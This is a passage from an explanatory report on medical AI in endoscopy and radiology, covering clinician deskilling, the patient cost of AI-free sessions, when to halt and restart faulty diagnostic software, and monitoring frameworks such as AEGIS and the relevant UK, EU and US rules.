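Mori told Scientific American that "there is no established solution against deskilling right now," but many specialists support trying to prevent it. In May 2026, Marchi and Corbetta surveyed 118 specialists from ten countries who perform lung and airway procedures. Of these, 84% saw a need for training sessions without AI, 86% thought simulation important for keeping up skills, 78% wanted hospitals to track performance over time, and 70% supported a required minimum number of procedures without AI. Few of these doctors work with much AI yet, so their answers reflect what they expect to help.

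**Regular sessions without AI**, a popular idea, may not be enough to preserve clinicians' skills. Endoscopists in the Polish study worked without AI on a large share of their days, far more than any hospital would schedule for practice, and their unaided detection still fell. A similar mixture in Japan was not associated with a decline. Regular unaided work may slow a loss of practice, but it may do little for attention if people treat the AI-free day as a gap between days with AI. We therefore can't assume that the alternate-day arrangement in the children's fracture study keeps doctors' skills intact, although it does keep them familiar with the unaided routine.

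**Tracking unaided performance** could reveal a decline before the AI is halted, though it wouldn't prevent the decline. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 28.4% to 22.4%, a hospital needs about 820 unaided colonoscopies before AI and 820 after. An endoscopist who does ten unaided procedures a week would take more than a year and a half to do the second 820. Individual monthly figures would mostly reflect chance, and managers who acted on them could blame people for bad luck. A hospital can get an answer sooner by pooling results across its staff, as long as it also records the patients' ages and the reasons for the examinations. Tracking has to begin before the hospital buys the AI, because it can't collect the baseline later.

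**Learning to read before using AI** makes sense for trainees, who could first complete a set number of unaided cases or a test. Only small studies, such as the one by Orzeszko and colleagues, which favours AI, have compared trainees who wait with trainees who start with AI at once. Barkun and colleagues recommend that early-career endoscopists practise both with and without it. In radiology, the read-first workflow is a middle course, because the trainee must search the whole image before the AI's marks appear. But knowing that help is coming may weaken the search. Budzyń and colleagues cite a mammography experiment in which readers' detection fell significantly when they expected support from AI.

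### The cost to patients

The main objection to AI-free sessions is that the patients in them may get worse care to make others safer during a halt that might never happen. Zhou cites a pooled analysis of 44 randomised trials with more than 36,000 patients, in which endoscopists found an adenoma in 44.7% of patients when they used AI and 36.7% when they did not.

If an endoscopy unit does 100 colonoscopies a week, 50 weeks a year, and keeps one in ten free of AI, about 40 fewer patients a year would have an adenoma found, at the trial rates. If the unit did no AI-free colonoscopies, its detection rate might fall by the full six points seen in the Polish study whenever the AI stopped. In a two-week halt, with 200 colonoscopies, 12 fewer patients would then have an adenoma found. Even if AI-free sessions prevented this whole loss, the benefit would match the harm only if halts totalled almost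 seven weeks a year. For most units, the sessions would do more harm than the deskilling they were meant to prevent.

The calculation depends on how much the AI helps, which is uncertain. When Zhou's hospital tried such software for three months, endoscopists found adenomas in 40.1% of patients with it and 41.8% without it, and the hospital didn't keep it. If a tool adds nothing, patients lose nothing when a session is done without it, but the hospital might also have little reason to pay for it. Many of the extra adenomas found with AI are tiny. For advanced growths and cancers, the pooled difference was only 1.2 percentage points, or six patients a year in the example. According to *Human-machine collaboration in colorectal cancer screening* (2026), nobody yet knows whether finding more tiny polyps reduces deaths from bowel cancer, and AI also leads endoscopists to remove more harmless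 ones.

The objection is strongest for trainees. In Norway they were the only group whose detection clearly rose with AI, so their patients would lose the most from a rule requiring them to work without it. A supervisor who watches the screen could make up for some of this loss, but that would take up the supervisor's time.

Radiologists can practise without AI on archived scans whose outcomes the hospital already knows, so no patient goes without the software. Endoscopists mostly lack this option. The same scans can serve as a test, since everyone reads the same cases and their readings can be checked against the known outcomes. This removes the two worst problems in the colonoscopy studies. Radiologists may concentrate harder in a test than on an ordinary shift, so the hospital should assume that the scores somewhat overstate their usual performance. They may also remember scans they have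 seen before, so each test needs a new set. Twelve chest CTs at ten minutes each would take a radiologist two hours. If the session comes straight after a normal week with AI, the department can also estimate how well its staff would read on the first day of a halt.

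## When is stopping safer than continuing, and when may the AI return?

Halting an AI system is more dangerous when a hospital is short of staff or its clinicians have lost some of their skill at working without AI, but leaving a faulty system running can be worse. Hospitals usually have to decide whether to halt a system before they know whether it is faulty, and the evidence may be one odd weekly figure or a radiologist's complaint.

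### A rule for halting

The choice depends on how many serious findings the department would miss, or report too late, in a day. Let

- *a* be that number with a sound AI
- *b* be that number with a faulty AI
- *f* be that number in the fallback mode

If the probability of a fault is *p*, the department can expect (1 − *p*)*a* + *pb* such findings a day with the AI on, and *f* with it off. When *b* is larger than *a*, halting is safer if

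p > (f − a) / (b − a)

Suppose *a* = 2, *b* = 12 and *f* = 3. The threshold is then 10%, so the department should halt if the chance of a fault is above 10%, even if the software is probably sound. If a shortage of radiologists raises *f* to 7, the threshold rises to 50%. A department with a weak fallback therefore needs much stronger evidence of a fault before it halts, and a real fault can harm patients while the department gathers that evidence.

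If the fallback is as good as the AI when it works properly, the threshold is zero and any suspicion of a fault justifies a halt. The worklist notifications in the LungIMPACT trial may have been close to this case, since patients got their CT scans no later without them. If the fallback is worse than even the faulty AI, the threshold is above 100%, and switching everything off would harm patients even when the fault is certain. The department then has to find more readers or stop only part of the system.

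The rule also needs an estimate of *p*. Suppose a weekly check raises an alarm in 80% of weeks with a fault and 5% of weeks without one. An alarm then multiplies the odds of a fault by 80/5 = 16. If the chance of a fault was 2% before the alarm, it is now about 25%. The department with the strong fallback should halt, while the one with the weak fallback should keep the AI on and investigate. But if the starting chance was 10%, perhaps because someone had just updated the scanner's software, the same alarm raises it to 64%, and both departments should halt.

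All of these inputs are uncertain, especially *b*, because nobody knows how much harm a fault does until they find it. With the strong fallback, the threshold is 20% if *b* is 7 and 5% if *b* is 22. A department can still check whether its decision would change within that range. If the chance of a fault is 25%, the decision stays the same because 25% is above both thresholds.

The rule also counts every finding equally. Suppose radiologists report four of the seven findings in the weak fallback a few hours late, and the department judges each delay a quarter as harmful as a miss. Then *f* falls from 7 to 4, and the threshold falls from 50% to 20%. False alarms can lead to unnecessary treatment, so they need a weight too.

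The fallback can also become more dangerous during a halt, as staff tire and the backlog grows. If *f* rises from 3 on the first day to 7 after two weeks, a halt that was justified at a 25% chance of a fault is no longer justified unless the evidence of a fault has grown stronger. Whoever orders a halt should therefore set a time to review it.

A department can justify stopping sooner if the halt is only partial. Suppose the department with the weak fallback has four equally busy scanners and suspects a fault on one. For that scanner alone, *a* is 0.5 and *b* is 3. If staff can handle the extra work from one scanner as well as the stronger department would, *f* is 0.75, and the threshold for that scanner falls from 50% to 10%.

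### How departments find faults

The most direct sign of a fault is a change in how often the AI agrees with radiologists' final reports. In an example from the Royal College of Radiologists, disagreement over collapsed lungs rises from 3% to 8% between two audits, which prompts a review of the affected cases and closer monitoring. This rise could easily be due to chance if each audit covered 100 cases (three disagreements, then eight), but is unlikely to be due to chance if each covered 400 (12, then 32).

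Over-reliance can hide such a change. The College prefers to check the AI against laboratory results or the patient's final outcome where they exist. For departments without software that can search reports, it also offers a simple audit in which someone reviews every X-ray the AI flagged. This measures false alarms but can't show that the AI has started to miss more disease, because it leaves out the unflagged X-rays.

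Brady and colleagues cite a survey in which a large majority of respondents did not regularly check their AI's accuracy. They suggest testing each tool on new local cases at least once a year where continuous monitoring isn't practical. A yearly test could leave a fault undetected for months, so it suits only tools whose errors do little immediate harm.

The AI's own output can give an earlier warning, because staff can see that the number of flags has changed without knowing the right answers. In the head-scan example, a fall in sensitivity from 90% to 50% reduced the flags from 135 to 95 per 1,000 scans. A hospital with 1,000 scans a week would normally see between about 113 and 157 flags, so 95 would stand out. A hospital with 100 scans a week would normally see between 7 and 20, so a drop to 9 or 10 would still be within the normal range.

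Changes in the input are another sign. Brady and colleagues recommend recording the scanner's make, the scanning protocol, the radiation dose and the patients' characteristics when the department accepts the AI, then watching for changes from that baseline. Such a change is a reason to test the AI, though it doesn't prove that the AI has become less accurate.

In *AEGIS*, a framework for overseeing medical AI that developers keep retraining, Afdideh, Astaraki and colleagues (2026) tested how many patients the framework's monitoring needs to detect a shift in the data. They used intensive-care records from two hospitals and scored each batch of patients by the share of 34 monitored measurements that had shifted. With 100 patients per batch, the score separated the two hospitals perfectly but never reached the alert threshold of 0.30. With 200 patients, it reached the threshold in 11% of batches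 from the second hospital, and with 500, in all of them. A small department may need weeks to collect 500 cases, so it would need a lower threshold or a way to combine evidence from several batches.

Failures to process a scan are easier to count, since the software either returned a result or didn't. The College wants suppliers to report failure rates and processing times. Staff may notice a fault before any of these figures change. SIIM's *Effective Strategies for Post Production Monitoring of AI Algorithms in Radiology* calls radiologists the "canaries in the coal mine". One complaint about a strange result is weak evidence, but three similar complaints in a shift warrant a phone call that night, before the weekly figures are in.

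### A scanner update in week six

Venugopal, Khubchandani and colleagues (2026), in *Postdeployment Monitoring and Surveillance Methods, Guidelines, and Possibilities for AI in Radiology*, give an example that runs from a fault to the AI's return. They recommend "human-on-the-loop" oversight, in which people supervise the system as a whole and step in when an alert calls for it. Their example follows a triage AI's results for scans from one scanner:

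- In week 6, the scanner received a software update.
- In week 7, the difference between the AI's current output and its baseline crossed the alert threshold.
- In week 8, staff looked for the cause and made a limited rollback. They paused the triage AI while they corrected errors in preprocessing, the steps that prepare images for the algorithm.
- After retesting, they turned the AI back on, and by week 10 its scores were back to normal.

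The example's caption doesn't identify a hospital or indicate whether the data are real. It is safest to read the example as a demonstration of the method, since it can't show how often such monitoring catches a fault in time.

The weekly score was the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how far apart two distributions are. If *P* is this week's distribution of outputs, *Q* is the baseline and *M* is the average of the two, then

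divergence = ½ Σ P log₂(P/M) + ½ Σ Q log₂(Q/M)

The result is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they don't overlap at all. In the simplest case, each scan is either flagged or not. If a fault like the one in the College's mammography example raises the flag rate from 16% to 48%, the divergence is about 0.088. If the head-scan software's sensitivity falls from 90% to 50%, the flag rate drops from 13.5% to 9.5% and the divergence is only about 0.003. The second fault leaves 40 more bleeds unflagged per 1,000 scans, yet its divergence is about a thirtieth of the first fault's. Comparing the full range of the AI's suspicion scores could reveal more, but a department should test its monitor on simulated misses as well as false alarms.

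Under this timeline, the AI also keeps running for at least part of a week after the alert. That may be tolerable for triage software, but it would be too long for software that clears scans on its own. If the hospital knows the date of a scanner update in advance, it can pause the AI on that scanner without waiting for an alert and test it on the new images before turning it back on.

### Who may stop the software?

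Several people and organisations can stop a system, and they differ in what they can switch off and what they are likely to notice:

| Who | What they can stop | What they are likely to notice |
|---|---|---|
| Radiologist on duty | A single result or, with standing permission, the function at that site | Odd or missing results |
| Department | One scanner, function or site | Audit results, weekly trends and complaints |
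| Hospital | Use in every department, or a platform that several tools share | Incidents in more than one department |
| Supplier | A version or product at all its customers | Similar faults at several hospitals |
| Regulator | Sale or use of the product across a country | Incident reports and manufacturers' findings |

The radiologist on duty knows the least about the system as a whole but can act soonest. With the figures for the strong fallback, halting sound software for an eight-hour night would add (3 − 2)/3, or about 0.3, missed serious findings, and leaving faulty software on would add (12 − 3)/3 = 3. This is a strong reason to give the radiologist in a department with the strong fallback standing permission to stop the AI. With the weak fallback, either mistake would add about 1.7 missed findings, so it makes sense for the radiologist to phone a senior colleague first, provided one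 is always available.

A supplier that hosts its own software can turn it off without the hospital's agreement. This may be the right decision, since the supplier can see faults across many customers, but it doesn't know how many radiologists each hospital has on duty. The contract should require the supplier to phone a named person before a planned stop and immediately after an emergency stop.

Regulators usually hear about faults late, so a hospital that waits for them to act could wait a long time. Afdideh and colleagues cite a review by Babic and colleagues of 943 adverse events involving AI devices in the FDA's database between 2010 and 2023. The database collects reports of individual events, and a gradual fall in accuracy doesn't count as one.

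### What laws and guidance require

In the UK, the Royal College of Radiologists' monitoring guidance lets departments set their own limits that trigger closer monitoring, extra checks or suspension. The College wants one named person to be responsible for monitoring and to report regularly to the clinical director, but it doesn't specify who may order a suspension, so each department has to decide that itself.

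The College tells departments to handle AI problems through existing processes such as DCB0160, the NHS standard for managing clinical risk when an organisation deploys, uses, maintains or decommissions health IT. The standard requires a clinical safety officer and a hazard log, a record of what could go wrong and how the organisation controls it. A hospital can list the loss of the AI in that log as a separate hazard, with the fallback mode as the control. Otherwise, the log may cover only the harm the software does while running.

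The UK government has accepted all 44 recommendations of a commission on AI in healthcare, including staged authorisation and stronger monitoring after a product goes into use, according to Arnold & Porter's *Virtual And Digital Health Digest* (2026). The government has promised a full implementation plan by spring 2027, according to a Portuguese-language news report, *Reino Unido vai monitorar dispositivos médicos baseados em IA* (2026).

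Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires that the people who oversee a high-risk system be able to interrupt it with a "stop" button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt "in a safe state". In a hospital, that means having a working fallback mode as well as a button.

Under Article 26, an organisation using a high-risk system must suspend it if there is reason to think that using the system as instructed may present a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. The organisation must also tell the supplier and the authorities without undue delay. The article doesn't mention the danger of stopping. A hospital with a weak fallback could therefore have a legal duty to suspend software even when, under the halting rule, it would be better to leave it on. Authorities may allow for this when they judge whether a risk is acceptable, but a hospital shouldn't count on that. A stronger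 fallback would remove most of the conflict.

In 2026 the EU postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for uses listed in the Act and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety laws. Medical devices are in the second group, so the later date appears to apply to most radiology software. However, the Act's list includes emergency patient triage, so suppliers of triage AI should check which date applies to them.

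Afdideh and colleagues point out that the EU's medical device rules remain the main law for these products, and that manufacturers have to satisfy both sets of rules. The trade article *Post Market Surveillance for AI in Medical Imaging* describes a similar division of work in European radiologists' recommendations, where manufacturers have most of the formal responsibility after a sale, while departments monitor performance and report incidents.

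US guidance focuses more on finding and fixing faults than on stopping the software. AHRQ, the federal agency for research on healthcare quality, advises hospitals to add AI categories to their incident reports, give front-line staff a way to flag worrying results, and compare the software's performance with the supplier's claims. The hospital's own governance group mostly decides whether to stop the software.

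The FDA mainly affects how soon a repaired product can return. Under its 2025 guidance on *predetermined change control plans*, a manufacturer can describe future changes and the tests each must pass. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new submission. A repair outside the plan may need a fresh review, which could extend a halt from days to months. Hospitals should ask suppliers which kinds of repair their plans cover.

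### Testing before the AI returns

The AI may return when the probability that it is still faulty falls below the threshold used to halt it. The department with the strong fallback should be more than 90% sure that the repair has worked, since waiting does its patients little harm. The department with the weak fallback can restart the AI once the repair is more likely than not to have worked, but should then monitor it closely.

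The first step is to find the cause. If the scores return to normal and nobody knows why, the fault may come back at the next busy period or software update. In the College's mammography example, the cause was a change in the contrast and processing of the images, and the site corrected the problem by setting a new threshold for flagging cases. The department also needs to know the cause to choose the right scans for the test. Archived scans with known diagnoses are quick to use and can reveal a fault in the AI itself, but they can't show whether the AI works with a scanner's new software, because they predate the update.

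The look-back can supply better test cases. In the earlier example, the faulty software handled 1,680 scans in a week, including those of 84 patients with the condition. Once radiologists have reread those scans, the department has a test set from the right scanner that includes the cases the software got wrong. The department should withhold some of these scans from the supplier during the repair, or the software may do well on them and fail on new ones.

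After that, the AI can run silently, with its results hidden from the clinicians treating patients. The College calls this *shadow mode*. Radiologists continue in the fallback mode, and someone compares their reports with the AI's results. Because the radiologists can't see the AI's marks, they can't copy its mistakes. The College also suggests measuring how much the AI would add:

enhanced detection rate = confirmed cases that only the AI found ÷ all confirmed cases

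If radiologists report 50 of 60 bleeds and the AI finds six of the other ten, the share of bleeds found only by the AI is six of 60, or 10%. A share near zero would mean the department loses little by leaving the AI off.

If the AI misses none of 60 patients with the condition during silent running, its true miss rate could still be as high as about 5%, by the same 3/*n* rule that applies to look-back samples. If 5% of patients have the condition, it takes about 1,200 scans to find 60 of them. That would take five days in a department that does 240 scans a day and two months in one that does 20.

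A department shouldn't require a perfect result, because software that normally finds 90% of cases has only about a 0.2% chance of finding all 60. A pass mark of 50 out of 60 works better, because that software would pass 97% of the time, while software still at a sensitivity of 70% would pass about 1% of the time. If there was a 30% chance before the test that the repair had left sensitivity at 70%, a pass would reduce that chance to less than 1%. But software with a sensitivity of 80% would pass about a third of the time, so monitoring has to continue after the restart.

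The return can then happen in stages. *Does It Work, Help, and Stay?* (2025) proposes testing new AI on a hospital's own past cases, then running a limited trial before full use, and continuing to monitor it afterward. The same order suits a restart. A department might begin with one scanner during the day, when colleagues are available, and add nights and other scanners if the results remain good. Software that clears scans without a human reader should return last, and at first radiologists should still read the scans it clears. Staff also need to know each day which scans the AI has resumed checking.

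### AEGIS, a set of rules for new versions

If the repair involves retraining the AI, the department receives a new version that may have faults of its own. AEGIS is meant for software that is retrained repeatedly. Each round includes separate checks of whether the new version may go into use and whether the version already in use is still safe.

The framework has three modules: one manages the data, one measures performance and changes in the patients, and one applies the decision rules. A fixed "golden" set of cases, which developers never use for training, is the benchmark for every version. Developers test the software on data from each new batch of patients before adding that data to the training set.

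The decision rules run in order of severity, and the first that applies determines the result. Afdideh and colleagues tested them on software that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection:

| Decision on the new version | Main trigger | Rounds in the sepsis test |
|---|---|---|
| Reject | Sensitivity below 65% | Round 10, at 42.8% |
| Clinical review | Sensitivity only just above the floor, or more than 1.5 points below the reference version | Round 7, at 70.2% against 72.3% |
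| Conditional approval | Between 30% and 70% of the monitored measurements have shifted | Round 6, at 41% |
| Approve | The version passes every check | Rounds 0 to 5, 8 and 9 |

An independent alarm goes off if the version in use performs too poorly on the new batch, performs much worse there than on the golden set, or if more than 90% of the measurements in the batch have shifted. In round 10, the researchers deliberately corrupted the data. The framework rejected the new version and raised an alarm about the old one, which left no version fit for use. A rule based only on minimum performance would have detected the problem in round 10 but missed those in rounds 6, 7 and 8.

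In round 8, the researchers distorted the data for a batch of 100 patients, which set off the alarm for the version in use. The framework still approved the new version because it had passed on the golden set. Afdideh and colleagues argue that the alarm strengthens the case for deploying the new version. But the golden set contained none of the distorted data, so passing on it doesn't show that the new version would perform any better on such data, and a hospital could replace one failing version with another.

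In a second test, the software outlined brain tumours on MRI scans and was scored from 0 (no overlap with the correct outline) to 1 (a perfect match). The framework rejected seven of the 12 retrained versions. The last five scored between 0.698 and 0.723, above the safety floor of 0.676 but below the last approved version's 0.742. If the rules had allowed a drop of slightly more than 0.019 from one approved version to the next, all five would have passed, and performance could have slipped from 0.742 to 0.698 in small steps. A hospital that compares a new version only with the previous one could miss the same gradual decline, so it should also compare each version with a fixed earlier standard.

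Both tests used past data, and the researchers chose the thresholds for illustration. No hospital has used these results to treat patients. The drift score detects changes in the measurements but not in what they mean for a patient's illness. Afdideh and colleagues recommend judging a version by the range of results consistent with the data when the sample is smaller than about 500, as it would be in most restart tests in a single department.

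AEGIS's decision rules also don't measure how well the fallback performs. If it rejects the new version and raises an alarm about the old one, the hospital still has to judge whether its own staff would miss fewer serious findings than the failing software.
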